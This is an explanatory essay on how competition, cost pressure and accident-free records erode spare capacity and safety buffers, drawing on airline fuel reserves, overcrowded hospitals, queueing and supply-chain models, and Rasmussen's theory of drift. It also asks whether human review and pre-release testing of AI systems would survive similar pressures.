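# How competition and cost-cutting remove spare capacity from engineered systems, and whether safety buffers around AI would last

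## What slack is and how it disappears

Slack is the stock, capacity, time, staff or money that a system holds beyond what normal operation needs. It costs money every day but is rarely used, and safety researchers have long argued that competition and cost-cutting erode it, especially when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Airliners carry slack as fuel. US federal regulations (eCFR, *Fuel supply*) require a domestic flight to leave with enough fuel to reach its destination, go on to the most distant alternate airport where one is required, and then fly for another 45 minutes. Airlines can and do load more. The added weight makes the aircraft burn more fuel. Most aircraft burn about one extra pound for every ten pounds they carry over 2,000 miles. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?*, Megan Ryerson and three colleagues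 studied about 570,000 flights by one large American airline in the year to May 2013. Virtually all of them landed with the 45-minute reserve unused. On a typical flight, 4.48% of the fuel burned went to carrying fuel that the flight never used. This cost the airline $223 million over the year, or about $610,000 a day.

*Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a flight from Cancun on 21 December 2023 with 301 people aboard. The aircraft reached Manchester in high winds, circled for about 20 minutes and gave up on landing there. East Midlands, its nominated alternate, turned it away. At Birmingham, a windshear warning at 240 feet made the crew break off the approach and declare a fuel emergency, and a busy controller still put another aircraft ahead of them. The 787 landed safely with 1,250 kg of fuel. Its final reserve, which international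 standards set at 30 minutes of flight for a jet, was 1,911 kg, so it had used about a third of that reserve. AVweb (2025) reported a closer call in October 2025, when a Ryanair Boeing 737 landed at Manchester with about six minutes of fuel left after three failed landing attempts in Storm Amy.

### The terms

A dentist's working day illustrates the other terms. Suppose the dentist works eight hours and sees twelve patients, each for 30 minutes with a ten-minute gap afterwards. Treatment fills six of the eight hours, so *utilisation*, the share of available capacity in use, is 0.75. The other two hours are slack. Because that slack falls between patients, it is also a *buffer*, meaning slack or a delay located where it can absorb a disturbance in one part of a system before it reaches the next. If the first patient's treatment takes 20 minutes longer than planned, the second patient starts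 ten minutes late and the third starts on time. *Coupling* is how quickly and unavoidably a disturbance in one part affects another, and these appointments are loosely coupled. If the dentist normally finishes at five and the building closes at six, the hour between is a *safety margin*, the distance between how a system normally runs and the point at which it fails.

If the dentist closes the gaps and sees sixteen patients, utilisation rises to 1 and income rises by a third. On a good day nobody notices any difference. But the same 20-minute overrun first thing in the morning now makes all fifteen later patients late, and the day ends at twenty past five.

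### Loose and tight coupling

Coupling became part of accident research through the sociologist Charles Perrow, who built a theory of accidents on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Accidents, Normal* sorts systems by two properties. One is complexity, meaning how easily the parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw. At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted, three of which had happened before, and operators could have handled any one of them alone. The other property is coupling, which determines whether a failure can spread. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody else can teach a class, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam is simple and tightly coupled, so engineers can understand what has failed and still be unable to isolate it.

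Perrow describes a loosely coupled system as one in which work can wait, its order can change, the goal can be reached in more than one way, and supplies, equipment and staff have some slack. Most of these are forms of slack, so cutting slack and tightening coupling are usually the same thing. Perrow also notes that designers have to build buffers into a tightly coupled system deliberately, while a loosely coupled one has buffers and substitutes that happen to be available. Because nobody planned these buffers, they don't appear on drawings and nobody has to approve their removal.

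Hospitals used to have a lot of this accidental protection. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a large American hospital where staff near the end of a routine operation could not move patient A out of the operating room because the recovery room was full. Patient B was still in the recovery room because no intensive care bed was free. Patient C had the intensive care bed but was well enough for an ordinary ward. Patient D had the ward bed and was well enough to go home, but was waiting for a relative to collect him. A few spare beds in any of those units would have kept his late lift home from delaying surgery. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. The paper's title is nuclear operators' slang for what happens when a boiler fills completely with water and suddenly becomes hard to control. In Cook and Rasmussen's account, going solid does not directly cause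 accidents, but it makes them more likely, harder to foresee and harder to recover from.

Perrow notes that almost all systems that started out both complex and tightly coupled have become simpler or looser. Air traffic control did so through separation rules and narrow routes. When computer clocks rolled over to the year 2000, many small systems failed, but the failures stayed local. Perrow took this as a sign that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought, even though people had done a lot of repair work beforehand. But he also points to the growing number of privatised American systems under competitive demands to run "hotter, faster, bigger".

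### Waste and insurance

Some slack should be cut, and the best case for cutting it comes from lean production, which grew out of Toyota's just-in-time system. In that system, each stage makes parts only as the next one uses them. Hopp and Spearman (2004), in *To Pull or Not to Pull*, define lean as minimising the cost of buffering variability, so a lean system can still have buffers. In 1945 Toyota's workers needed two to three hours to change the set-up of a large press. Change-overs that long force a factory to make parts in big batches and store them. By 1971 some change-overs took three minutes, and the stock that had covered for the slow ones was waste in a strict sense, because the reason for keeping it was gone.

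Factories that run lean also find faults sooner. By Little's law, the number of parts in process equals the output rate multiplied by the time each part spends in process. If a line finishes 100 parts an hour with 1,000 in process, each part therefore spends ten hours on the line. If the first machine starts making bad parts and only the final inspection catches them, the line will hold 1,000 bad parts when the fault is found. With only 200 parts in process, the inspection would catch the fault after two hours and 200 bad parts. Less stock also means fewer parts to scrap when a design changes. Advocates of lean compare cutting stock to lowering the water in a river to find the rocks, because each cut exposes a problem, and solving it makes the next cut possible.

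The comparison works for faults that are always present and do limited damage when the line hits one. Lowering the water doesn't expose rare threats, such as a flood that comes every thirty years. It also doesn't remove the need for a buffer. *Inventory-Time Buffers vs. Capacity Buffers Tradeoff in Project Production Systems* takes as a starting point what Hopp and Spearman call the law of variability buffering, which holds that some combination of inventory, time and capacity always absorbs variability. A manager who cuts stock or capacity while demand stays as erratic as before has only moved the buffer, often into other people's waiting time, as happened to patients in the solid hospital.

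Slack that is still needed, but only rarely, is insurance. In normal times it sits unused, just as waste does, and a quiet record does little to distinguish the two. If a reserve is vital in one year out of a hundred, the chance of ten years in a row without needing it is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. For a useless reserve the chance is 100%, so a quiet decade is only about 1.1 times as likely if the reserve is useless as it is if the reserve is essential. Yet the accounts include ten years of carrying costs and leave out the disaster that the reserve would have prevented.

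Even with good data, it is hard to separate useful spare capacity from waste. Ryerson and colleagues counted some of the airline's unused fuel as avoidable, namely any beyond the amount with which 99% of the past year's flights would have landed without touching the reserve, plus fuel for alternate airports that the rules did not require. Carrying this portion accounted for $51.7 million of the $223 million. A diversion to another airport adds about $25,000 in direct operating costs, so the extra fuel pays for itself if it prevents roughly 2,000 diversions a year. If it prevents fewer, it is mostly waste, at least on cost grounds, but the crew of a flight that lands normally cannot tell which is the case.

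### Why competition should matter, and four ways to lose a buffer

In Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a planet where a solar flare strikes once in an eon and kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Animals with shields use 1% more energy. Between flares the unshielded animals outcompete them, so almost no animals have shields when the next flare comes, even though none has made a mistake. If using 1% more energy means having 1% fewer offspring, the ratio of shielded to unshielded animals halves about every 69 generations. Alexander's solution is a rule that binds all the competitors at once. The 45-minute fuel requirement is such a rule, because every airline must carry the same reserve and none can undercut the others by carrying less.

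Three-quarters of the flights in the study carried at least 13 minutes of voluntary contingency fuel above the 99% level. Competition had not yet removed this extra fuel, even though airlines watch weight closely. This does not fit the parable, which predicts that any slack the rule does not cover should disappear.

Buffers can disappear in four ways. *Outright removal* is the easiest to see, because somebody decides to do without the buffer and the decision has a date and a saving. An airline would be doing this if it stopped loading fuel for alternate airports that the rules do not require.

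*Thinning* happens in small steps. Organisations do not know exactly where the danger point lies, so they keep to a working limit some way short of it. Cook and Rasmussen describe how, when people cross that limit and nothing goes wrong, it gradually moves closer to the danger point and the exception becomes ordinary practice. A painful, public accident moves the limit back all at once. This is part of Jens Rasmussen's wider theory of drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice toward the point of failure. One buffer can also become the argument for thinning another. Ryerson and colleagues suggest that the regulator could encourage airlines to trim contingency fuel by spelling out how a flight that runs short might use part of its reserve. On their figures this is reasonable, since such flights would be rare, but it leaves the reserve serving both purposes.

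Running a system harder can also use up its buffer, because the load grows while the capacity stays the same. Cook and Rasmussen quote Larry Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems", according to which every system always operates at its capacity and people turn each improvement into more output. The solid hospital may not have lost any beds. It had more patients for the same beds, and it gained financially by spreading its fixed costs over more patients. Perrow's example is the American power reactor, which utilities scaled up from a smaller and safer naval design for the sake of economies of scale. Utilisation figures will show this kind of loss if somebody keeps them, but an inventory of equipment will not.

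The last way is *erosion*, in which a buffer formally remains but protects less. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring well. It hired more traders and cut the number of property inspectors, and those who remained were short of time and took on overly risky properties. Losses from fires and explosions rose, but the trading profits more than covered them, and the public bore the damage. Erosion also occurs when people approve things without reading them. A buffer can also be ineffective from the start. The 787's flight plan listed East Midlands as its alternate, but controllers there refused the aircraft because of confusion over what the airport could handle, even though it could have taken a 787.

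Erosion is the hardest of the four to detect, because an eroded buffer is still included in a count of buffers. Counts of spare capacity can also be too low. Cook and Rasmussen report that staff in full hospitals hide capacity from each other, for instance by claiming that a free bed is still being cleaned.

### The question and the evidence that bears on it

Do cost pressure and a record without accidents generally remove buffers, and would they also remove the buffers around AI? Those buffers include a person who approves an AI system's actions before they take effect, and a period of testing before a company releases a new model. They consist mostly of time and human attention, which are harder to count than stock in a warehouse, so thinning and erosion are the losses to look for first.

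Formal models can show whether, and under what conditions, a well-run firm would cut its slack too far without anyone making an error, but not how many firms meet those conditions. Rasmussen's theory supplies a mechanism, though it is loose enough to fit nearly any accident after the fact. Accident investigations give the most detail, down to who signed what, but they start from failures. Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant blame A and B, and nobody checks the plants that had both and never had an accident.

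Long runs of inventory figures and electricity reserve margins (the supply capacity above expected peak demand) avoid that problem, because they cover companies and years in which nothing went wrong. They could also count against the claim, by showing buffers that grew under competition. But they measure the size of buffers, so they miss erosion almost entirely. Buffers that have lasted for decades under cost pressure, such as the fuel reserve, are the natural place to look for what makes a buffer last. Statistical comparisons and experiments come closest to separating the effect of pressure, or of a period without accidents, from everything else that changed at the same time, though they usually cover one industry or one laboratory task. The record of checks on AI systems is the most direct evidence on whether safety buffers around AI would last, but it is also the shortest, and the systems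 being checked have kept changing.

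## What formal models say about how much slack a firm will keep

A firm can keep too little slack without making any mistake. The simplest model that shows why is the newsvendor problem, which inventory managers use for goods they must order before they know how many will sell. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* introduces it with a street seller who buys newspapers each morning and scraps the unsold ones at night.

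The seller should keep adding papers as long as the expected gain from one more covers the expected loss. Let Q be the stock and F(Q) the probability that demand turns out to be Q or less. The last unit sells with probability 1 − F(Q), which saves the firm Cu, the cost of being one unit short. It stays unsold with probability F(Q), which costs the firm Co, the loss on one surplus unit. The expected gain and loss balance at the best stock, Q*, where

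F(Q*) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

The rule assumes one order per period, a known spread of demand, and costs that grow in proportion to the shortage or the surplus.

Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If each unit of shortage costs the firm nine times as much as each unit of surplus, F(Q*), the probability that the firm's best stock covers demand, is 0.9. The firm stocks about 126 units and runs short in one period out of ten. But a shortage may also hurt other people, such as patients who go without a drug. If counting their losses raises the cost of a shortage to 99 times that of a surplus, F(Q*) rises to 0.99 and the best stock for society is about 147 units, 21 more than the firm keeps.

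The extra buffer would be cheap relative to the losses it prevents. If a surplus unit costs $1, holding 147 units instead of 126 raises the firm's expected costs from about $35 to $47 a period and cuts other people's expected losses from about $85 to $6. Those people could in principle pay the firm $12 to save themselves $79, but they would have to find each other, agree on how to split the payment and check that the firm was holding the extra units.

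Under the rule, competition can shrink a firm's buffer by cutting its profit margin. In another of MIT OpenCourseWare's examples, a shoe company buys pairs for $40, sells them for $60 and clears leftovers at $30. It expects to sell 500 pairs, with a standard deviation of 100, and should order 544. If a rival forces its price down to $50, a missed sale and a leftover pair each cost $10, and the best order is 500, with no buffer. At $45 the best order is about 457, and the company would run out in about two seasons out of three. Competition can also enlarge the buffer, because a customer who finds an empty shelf may switch to a rival for good, which raises the cost of being short.

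### Why the last cuts hurt most

The newsvendor rule treats every missing unit as equally costly. When people or jobs wait in line, the cost of lost slack rises much faster than that. In the simplest queue, as lecture slides from the University of Calgary set out, the average time a job spends in the system, waiting included, is

T = S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average service time and ρ is utilisation. At 80% utilisation a job takes five times its service time, at 90% ten times and at 95% twenty times.

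The formula assumes a single server, jobs that arrive at random at a constant average rate regardless of the length of the line, and nobody giving up waiting. It also assumes that service times vary at random, with many short jobs and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). The result is a long-run average. Less variation makes the curve gentler. If every job takes the same time, the wait before service halves, so at 95% utilisation a job takes 10.5 service times from arrival to completion instead of 20. That time still grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%.

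Suppose a manager starts with a repair crew that is idle half the time and cuts its idle share in steps of five percentage points. The first step, to 45% idle, lengthens the average job, including waiting, from 2 service times to 2.2. The first eight steps together bring the idle share down to 10% and add 8 service times to the average job. The ninth step alone adds another 10. Anyone who judges the ninth cut by the earlier ones will therefore expect far less delay than it causes. The same is true when the crew is a group of people reviewing the work of AI systems.

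A trial run can mislead too, because a busy queue takes a long time to reach its long-run average wait. A queue that starts empty needs on the order of 90 service times to settle when utilisation is 80%, and about 1,560 when it is 95%. If jobs take an hour and the crew works around the clock, that is about four days and more than two months, respectively. A manager who tests the 95% schedule for two weeks will probably see shorter waits than it will eventually produce.

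Networks of firms can have a similar threshold. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) simulates firms that need perishable inputs with no substitutes and hold some stock in case a supplier falls short. Above a critical level of stock, the economy absorbs random fluctuations in each firm's productivity. Below it, a large economy almost surely collapses eventually. Total output swings more widely as stocks fall toward the critical level, which gives a warning at the level of the whole economy. Martin and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms toward that level because stock costs money, but they do not model this pressure. They also find that the fragile region below the critical level disappears if firms have enough alternative suppliers and can switch to them quickly.

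### How little a quiet record reveals

A firm that goes ten years without needing a reserve learns little about whether the reserve is vital or useless, and another ten years add little more. The chance of going twenty years without needing it is about 0.82 if the risk of needing it is 1% a year, and about 0.98 if the risk is 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 45% after those twenty years.

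Whether a buffer is worth having can depend on which of the two risks is the true one. A reserve that costs $1 million a year and prevents a loss of $300 million saves an average of $3 million a year if the risk is 1%, but only $300,000 if it is 0.1%. A manager who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would value the reserve at $1.65 million a year before the quiet years and about $1.53 million after them, still well above its cost. A manager who cuts the reserve because nothing has happened is drawing a much stronger conclusion than the record supports.

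Starting from even odds, it would take about 254 years without a disaster to make a yearly risk of 0.1% ten times as likely as a risk of 1%. An industry can learn faster by pooling its records, since 25 similar plants accumulate 250 plant-years in a decade, but this works only if their risks are alike and independent. It can also count near misses, the events that could have caused harm but did not because of luck or a last protection. If near misses are ten times as common as disasters, the two risks imply near-miss rates of 10% and 1% a year. Twenty years without a near miss would then cut the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 13%.

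All of this assumes that the risk stays constant. If a firm has been reducing its buffers during the years without accidents, the early part of its record comes from a safer system than the one it now runs.

### Selection, limited liability and rescue

Competition can remove buffers even if every manager understands the risk. Suppose that each year a firm has a 1% chance of a shock that will destroy it unless it has a buffer. Over ten years, about 90% of firms without buffers will avoid a shock, and throughout that time they can charge less than firms with buffers. If shocks strike firms independently, the unbuffered group loses about 1% of its members each year. The group still gains market share if its survivors grow slightly more than 1% a year faster than the firms with buffers. The unshielded animals in Scott Alexander's parable of the solar flare win in the same way.

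If a shock strikes every firm at once, as a pandemic does, there is a 90% chance that all the unbuffered firms get through the decade and a 10% chance that they all fail together. A buffered firm still in business after they failed would have the market to itself, which is a reason to keep a buffer. But if the buffer costs $1 million a year and the shock comes once a century on average, the firm would have to earn about $100 million extra in the year of the shock to recover that cost. It would also have to stay solvent until then, while cheaper rivals take its customers, and hope that the government does not cap prices in the emergency.

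Limited liability weakens the incentive further, because shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. Consider a company worth $50 million that has a 1% chance each year of an accident causing $400 million of damage. The expected damage is $4 million a year, but the owners' share of it is only $500,000. A buffer that costs $1 million a year and prevents the accident would benefit society as a whole, but the owners would lose money on it. If they also expect the state to cover half of their loss, the buffer is worth $250,000 a year to them. Similarly, under the newsvendor rule, a firm that expects a rescuer to bear half its cost of being short will stock 118 units instead of 126.

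Lenders and insurers could correct some of this by charging more to companies with thin buffers, but only if they can see the buffers. They can easily check cash or stock in a warehouse, but it is hard to check how carefully an inspector works.

### When firms hold too little, and when they hold too much

Recent economic models compare how much firms choose to spend on protection against supply failures with how much a planner would choose for society as a whole. Two forces push firms toward too little protection. A firm that stays open in a crisis gives its customers more value than it can charge for, and it keeps firms that depend on its products running, but it has no reason to count either benefit in full. A third force, which economists call business stealing, pushes the other way. When a firm stays open while its rivals are down, part of its profit comes from sales the rivals would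 otherwise have made, so protection can be worth more to the firm than to society. Much of the disagreement between the models comes from which forces they include and how strong those forces are.

In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) build a model in which firms can end up on the edge of collapse. Each product needs several custom-made inputs, each input has several possible suppliers, and each supply link works with some probability. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working link to a supplier that can itself produce. Suppose there are two inputs, two possible suppliers for each, and a very long supply chain. Solving the model for this case shows that about 97% of firms can produce when each link works 90% of the time, 86% when links work 85% of the time, and none when they work 84% of the time. If each product needs only one custom-made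 input, output still declines as links become less reliable, but without a sudden collapse.

Firms in the model can pay to strengthen their links. Elliott and colleagues show that, over a range of productivity levels, firms acting on their own invest just enough to stay on the brink of collapse, where a small shock to all links at once brings production down. A planner would never choose that position, because a little more investment by every firm would bring a very large benefit. Each firm captures only a small part of that benefit, so it would rather the others paid. This holds even when firms know that a shock may come, provided it is unlikely enough. A subsidy for stronger links raises output but can still leave the network in the same position.

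The market sometimes provides the right amount of slack. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) models firms that need a single critical input and can pay for a backup supplier at home or abroad. If a 1% price rise reduces purchases by the same percentage at every price level, the benefit to consumers that firms ignore exactly offsets the business they take from each other. Once the government has corrected for firms charging more than their costs, it has no reason to intervene in their choice of suppliers. Without that correction, it should subsidise backups.

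Firms can instead spend too much on backup suppliers if buyers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, which Grossman and colleagues describe as true of many consumer goods. Business stealing then generally outweighs the benefit to consumers, and if the pricing problem is corrected, the best policy is to discourage backups. This result deserves weight because the assumption about buyers is ordinary, but it also depends on a very short supply chain. Each firm sells straight to consumers, so no other producer has to stop work when one firm fails.

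A longer chain brings that missing benefit back. In Grossman, Helpman and Sabal's *Optimal Resilience in Multi-Tier Supply Chains* (2024), firms at every stage can protect their own plants and pay to have more suppliers. Firms in the middle of the chain may keep too much slack, so that the best policy is to tax their protection. This happens because the government in the model already subsidises purchases between firms, which makes staying open more profitable for a firm than it is valuable to society. Where the government cannot subsidise purchases, the best policy usually supports suppliers near the start of the chain more than those near the end.

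Specialised parts can also leave supply chains with too little resilience. *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains* (Ferrari and Pesaresi, 2025) treats slack as how easily a manufacturer can replace a supplier. A battery maker that tailors its product to one kind of electric car earns more per battery, but fewer car makers can use it. If a car maker then cannot find a compatible battery, its tyre and camera suppliers lose sales too, and the battery maker has no reason to take those losses into account. As a result, supply chains produce more in normal times but recover more slowly than they should. In the simple version of the model, the problem disappears when production needs only one input. Ferrari and Pesaresi find that common standards, such as the European rule on USB-C chargers, generally help. Their conclusion still holds when firms can keep inventories or buy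 the same part from several suppliers.

*When Protection Hurts* (2026) points out that research on resilience usually assumes that more protection never does harm, and offers a model in which protective actions beyond a threshold cause losses of their own. A familiar example is a run on a part, when every buyer orders extra to be safe and the extra orders create the shortage. Each firm is trying to build a buffer, but together they make the system less stable.

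### Whether more competition makes it worse

The models differ on whether competition is to blame for low spare capacity. *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) attributes it to too little competition. In its model, a few suppliers sell similar but not identical inputs and must install capacity before they know demand. Extra capacity lowers a supplier's costs when demand is high, but competition between suppliers passes part of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. A supplier that built too little can raise its price and protect its margin. Each supplier therefore tends to install too little capacity, even if it is perfectly rational and there are no rare disasters to prepare for.

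Buyers could in theory solve the problem of too little capacity by ordering ahead, which would guarantee the supplier's income. But in this model they order ahead only enough to cover the lowest demand they might face, and buy the rest on the day. Adding suppliers reduces the mark-up on costs and brings capacity closer to the right level, so Capponi and colleagues recommend stronger competition along with subsidies for capacity.

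Elliott and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about new entrants. High profits attract more firms, competition lowers each firm's profit, and firms then spend less on keeping their supply links strong. This process tends to stop just short of the point where production would collapse. The models differ in what a firm earns when it runs short. For Elliott and colleagues, a firm that cannot produce earns nothing, so its profit margin is the reward for staying open, as in the shoe company's case. For Capponi and colleagues, scarcity raises the margin, which partly offsets the firm's losses from a shortage.

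The effect of competition on a buffer therefore depends on whether a firm without one would lose sales or raise its prices. Safety buffers seem closer to the first case, because a plant that has burned down can't sell anything, even at a higher price. If so, competition should weaken them by thinning profit margins. But a firm that expects to lose customers permanently after an accident has a reason to keep a larger buffer, and we can't tell from these models how often customers leave.

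### How large the gap is

A model's assumptions determine the direction of an effect, and a reader can check them against a particular industry. The size of the effect depends on quantities that are hard to measure. For example, the newsvendor example assumed that the full cost of a shortage is 99 times the cost of a surplus. If the true ratio is 30, the right stock is about 137 instead of 147, and the gap between what the firm holds and what society wants is half as wide.

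Estimates for whole economies vary more because they depend on how easily people find substitutes. Martin and colleagues cite a dispute over Europe's loss of Russian gas in 2022. By one calculation, a standard network model could match supply to demand only if prices rose 35-fold, but much of the actual adjustment came from rationing and from customers using less. Calvó López and Golub, in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains*, stress that an economy has many more possible substitutes than any single company does. A model of one manufacturer's search for a missing part may therefore describe that manufacturer well but overstate the damage to everyone else. Estimating how much slack firms have given up requires a model fitted to company records, like the one the economist Julio Ortiz fitted for inventories.

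## Rasmussen's model of drift toward the boundary of safe operation

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described how a buffer can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. In the economic models, by contrast, someone decides how much slack a firm will hold. Rasmussen began by studying control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led him to study the operators, then their managers, and then regulators and lawmakers.

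Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, criticized accident reviews, which often name human error as a deciding factor in 70 to 80% of cases. He pointed out that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can stage a strike by following every rule. An investigator can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule by following normal practice, but punishing that person does not explain how the practice became dangerous.

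### Three boundaries and two pressures

A crew that repairs pumps at a chemical plant can do each job in many ways, but three boundaries limit its choice. If repairs cost too much, the firm fails. If they take too much effort, the crew can't keep up. If the crew leaves out too much, a repair ends in an accident. This last limit is the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which operation is unsafe.

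Between these boundaries the crew has plenty of freedom, and its practice varies from day to day as tools go missing, colleagues fall ill, or somebody tries the steps in a different order. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give the variation a direction. Managers push for lower costs, creating what Rasmussen calls a cost gradient, and workers notice which variations are easier, creating an effort gradient. The crew keeps the variations that save money or effort and drops the others. Together, the two pressures push practice away from bankruptcy and overwork and toward the boundary where accidents happen.

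A slight bias is enough to move a crew's practice toward the safety boundary over time. Suppose the practice shifts by one small step each week, with 55% of the steps toward the boundary and 45% away from it. After 100 weeks the crew is on average ten steps closer, about as far as chance alone would typically have moved it in either direction. After ten years it is on average 52 steps closer, more than twice what chance would typically produce. A supervisor who compares this month with last month will see only random variation.

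Competition strengthens the cost gradient. Rasmussen argues that commercial success often comes from working at the edge of accepted practice, and that a firm working there risks crossing it.

### Why layered protections decay

Plants with dangerous processes usually rely on defence in depth, meaning several independent protections, so that one can fail without causing an accident. The weakness Rasmussen saw is that when somebody disables or skips one protection, nothing visible happens, because the others still hold.

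Suppose that ten times a year somebody at the plant shuts the wrong valve before a pump repair. A second worker checks the valves, the crew then reads a pressure gauge before unbolting the pump, and if liquid still escapes, an automatic valve cuts it off. If each protection independently fails to stop one mistake in a hundred, an accident happens about once in 100,000 years. The second worker catches about ten mistakes a year, so everyone can see that this check matters. But a mistake reaches the gauge only once in ten years and the automatic valve only once in a thousand, so if the automatic valve rusts open, ordinary work will not reveal it.

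Now the crew starts skipping the gauge when it is short of time. If the automatic valve worked, this would raise the risk to one accident in 1,000 years, which might seem acceptable in return for faster repairs. Because the valve has rusted, the risk is one accident in ten years. The plant still has a better than one-in-three chance of going a decade without an accident.

The crew wrongly assumes that the other protections are intact. Rasmussen argues that the boundary of safe behaviour for one person depends on what others have done to the remaining defences, and nobody doing daily work can see all of them. He concludes that layered defences are "likely to degenerate systematically through time" when pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates. In his leading example, the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people in separate parts of a shipping company had each been saving money or time before the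 accident. Once defences have degraded that far, in his view, an accident needs only a trigger, and if one slip does not set it off, another probably will.

Reliability calculations for layered protection assume that the layers are maintained. Rasmussen and a colleague showed in 1962 that safety systems with redundant parts could easily reach extreme reliability, provided that people kept to certain limits on repair policy and quality. Testing and repairing a backup costs money every year and brings no visible benefit, so it is tempting to cut. If Rasmussen's drift model is right, backups should decay sooner than checks that catch something every month.

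### What the model implies about prevention

Safety campaigns counteract the pressures to cut costs and reduce effort. Rasmussen expected them to work only while they continue, because those pressures never stop. A company that ends its campaign after a few good years should therefore expect practice to start moving toward the boundary of safe operation again.

The problem with widening the safety margin is that people adapt to it. Rasmussen cites research on anti-lock brakes and Copenhagen's separate bicycle paths, where road users' adaptation offset the intended gain. A driver with better brakes can go faster and brake later, and end up no safer than before. The change can even do harm if it leaves people less room to recover once they lose control.

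Rasmussen thinks people respond to how a task feels as they do it, not to an estimate of its risk. If so, they should compensate more for safety margins they can feel, such as better brakes, than for those they can't, such as a spare automatic valve. He does not claim that people always compensate fully, which would mean that added margins never help. But a manager can see what the spare valve costs, so the margin that workers don't use up is still exposed to budget cuts.

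Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to find the boundary, make it visible and let people practise working near it. At the pump plant, a display could show whether a line is under pressure and when the automatic valve last passed a test. Managers could then cut only the steps that add nothing. He suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that decays unpredictably under pressure. This is an argument for removing some buffers, but it depends on knowing where the boundary lies.

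### Hospitals without spare beds

Cook and Rasmussen used the model to explain the hospital that "went solid", where one patient's late lift home could hold up another patient's surgery. They describe a hospital's current way of working as an operating point that moves between the three boundaries. A disturbance moves the point only a little while units have spare beds, but a minor event can move it a long way when every unit is full. A full hospital therefore needs to stay further from the boundary of safe operation, but Cook and Rasmussen expect hospitals to go solid when they are already close to it.

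In one of their cases, a team had already anaesthetised a patient when it learned that no intensive care bed would be free after the operation, because the patient due to leave had become too ill to move. The team cancelled the operation. Staff at the hospital had got used to starting surgery expecting a bed to become available. This habit is a small example of drift, and it did harm only because the hospital had no spare bed when that expectation was wrong.

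The ways staff and managers adapt to a full hospital can make things worse. During the five weeks in which the other hospital stayed solid, managers paired each new surgical patient with a patient they expected to leave, and senior managers got involved in moment-to-moment decisions about beds. Cook and Rasmussen also describe doctors who hold an intensive care bed for their own next case by keeping a patient there after he is ready to leave. This makes sense for each doctor but keeps the hospital full.

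These observations come from a few hospitals, and Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that researchers had done little to measure where a hospital's operating point lies or how it moves.

### Simulations and field studies

Rasmussen drew his model as a diagram, with no equations or quantities. Morrison and Wears turned it into a system dynamics model in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, which they presented in 2017 and published in full in 2021. A system dynamics model simulates how quantities accumulate and feed back on one another over time. Theirs simulates an organisation under pressure to improve its performance. The limit that the organisation treats as acceptable drifts, and the organisation can end up running a very high risk of catastrophe. In a variety of scenarios, the model reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described, and experiments with it suggested some ways of making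 such a system safer.

In their model, the pressures Rasmussen named are enough to produce drift. This is a useful check, because gaps in the logic of a verbal theory can go unnoticed. But the model's structure came from Rasmussen's account, so its agreement with that account is not evidence that real organisations drift, or of how quickly they do.

Other simulations have started from real organisations. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* lists seven, including one of the Westray mine in Nova Scotia, where an explosion killed miners in 1992. Like an accident investigation, the mine model is limited by starting from a case that ended badly. Another simulation, by Rudolph and Repenning, is about how organisations cope with a steady stream of ordinary interruptions. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson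 and colleagues, 2005) models the safety culture of NASA's crewed space programme.

Researchers can observe drift in hospitals before anything goes wrong. Williams (2011), in *Developing a System Resilience Approach to the Improvement of Patient Safety*, studied two English hospitals in winter, when demand for beds was high. Williams, a former health service chief executive, added a fourth boundary to the model, which a hospital crosses when it misses government targets. A regulator that sets targets for speed adds another pressure toward the safety boundary.

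Williams followed the hospitals through a norovirus outbreak and a surge in emergency admissions after Christmas. They opened extra beds and put more medical patients on wards meant for other specialties, while trying not to cancel planned operations. He found that staff came to regard lower standards of care as normal, as Rasmussen's model would predict. But gradual drift was only one of five patterns he identified. In others, an overcrowded hospital tipped or collapsed toward failure as its problems made each other worse. Rasmussen's model leaves out this part of what happens when spare capacity runs out. Two hospitals are too few to show how common any of the patterns is.

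### Vaughan, Snook and Dekker

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a closely related idea, the *normalisation of deviance*, about how people judge risk. An organisation accepts a small departure from its standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which applies the concept to AI laboratories, contrasts it with the "amoral calculator" view, in which managers knowingly break a safety rule after weighing the advantages and disadvantages. The difference affects the remedy, because a large fine should deter a calculating manager but will have less effect on people who do not think they are breaking a rule.

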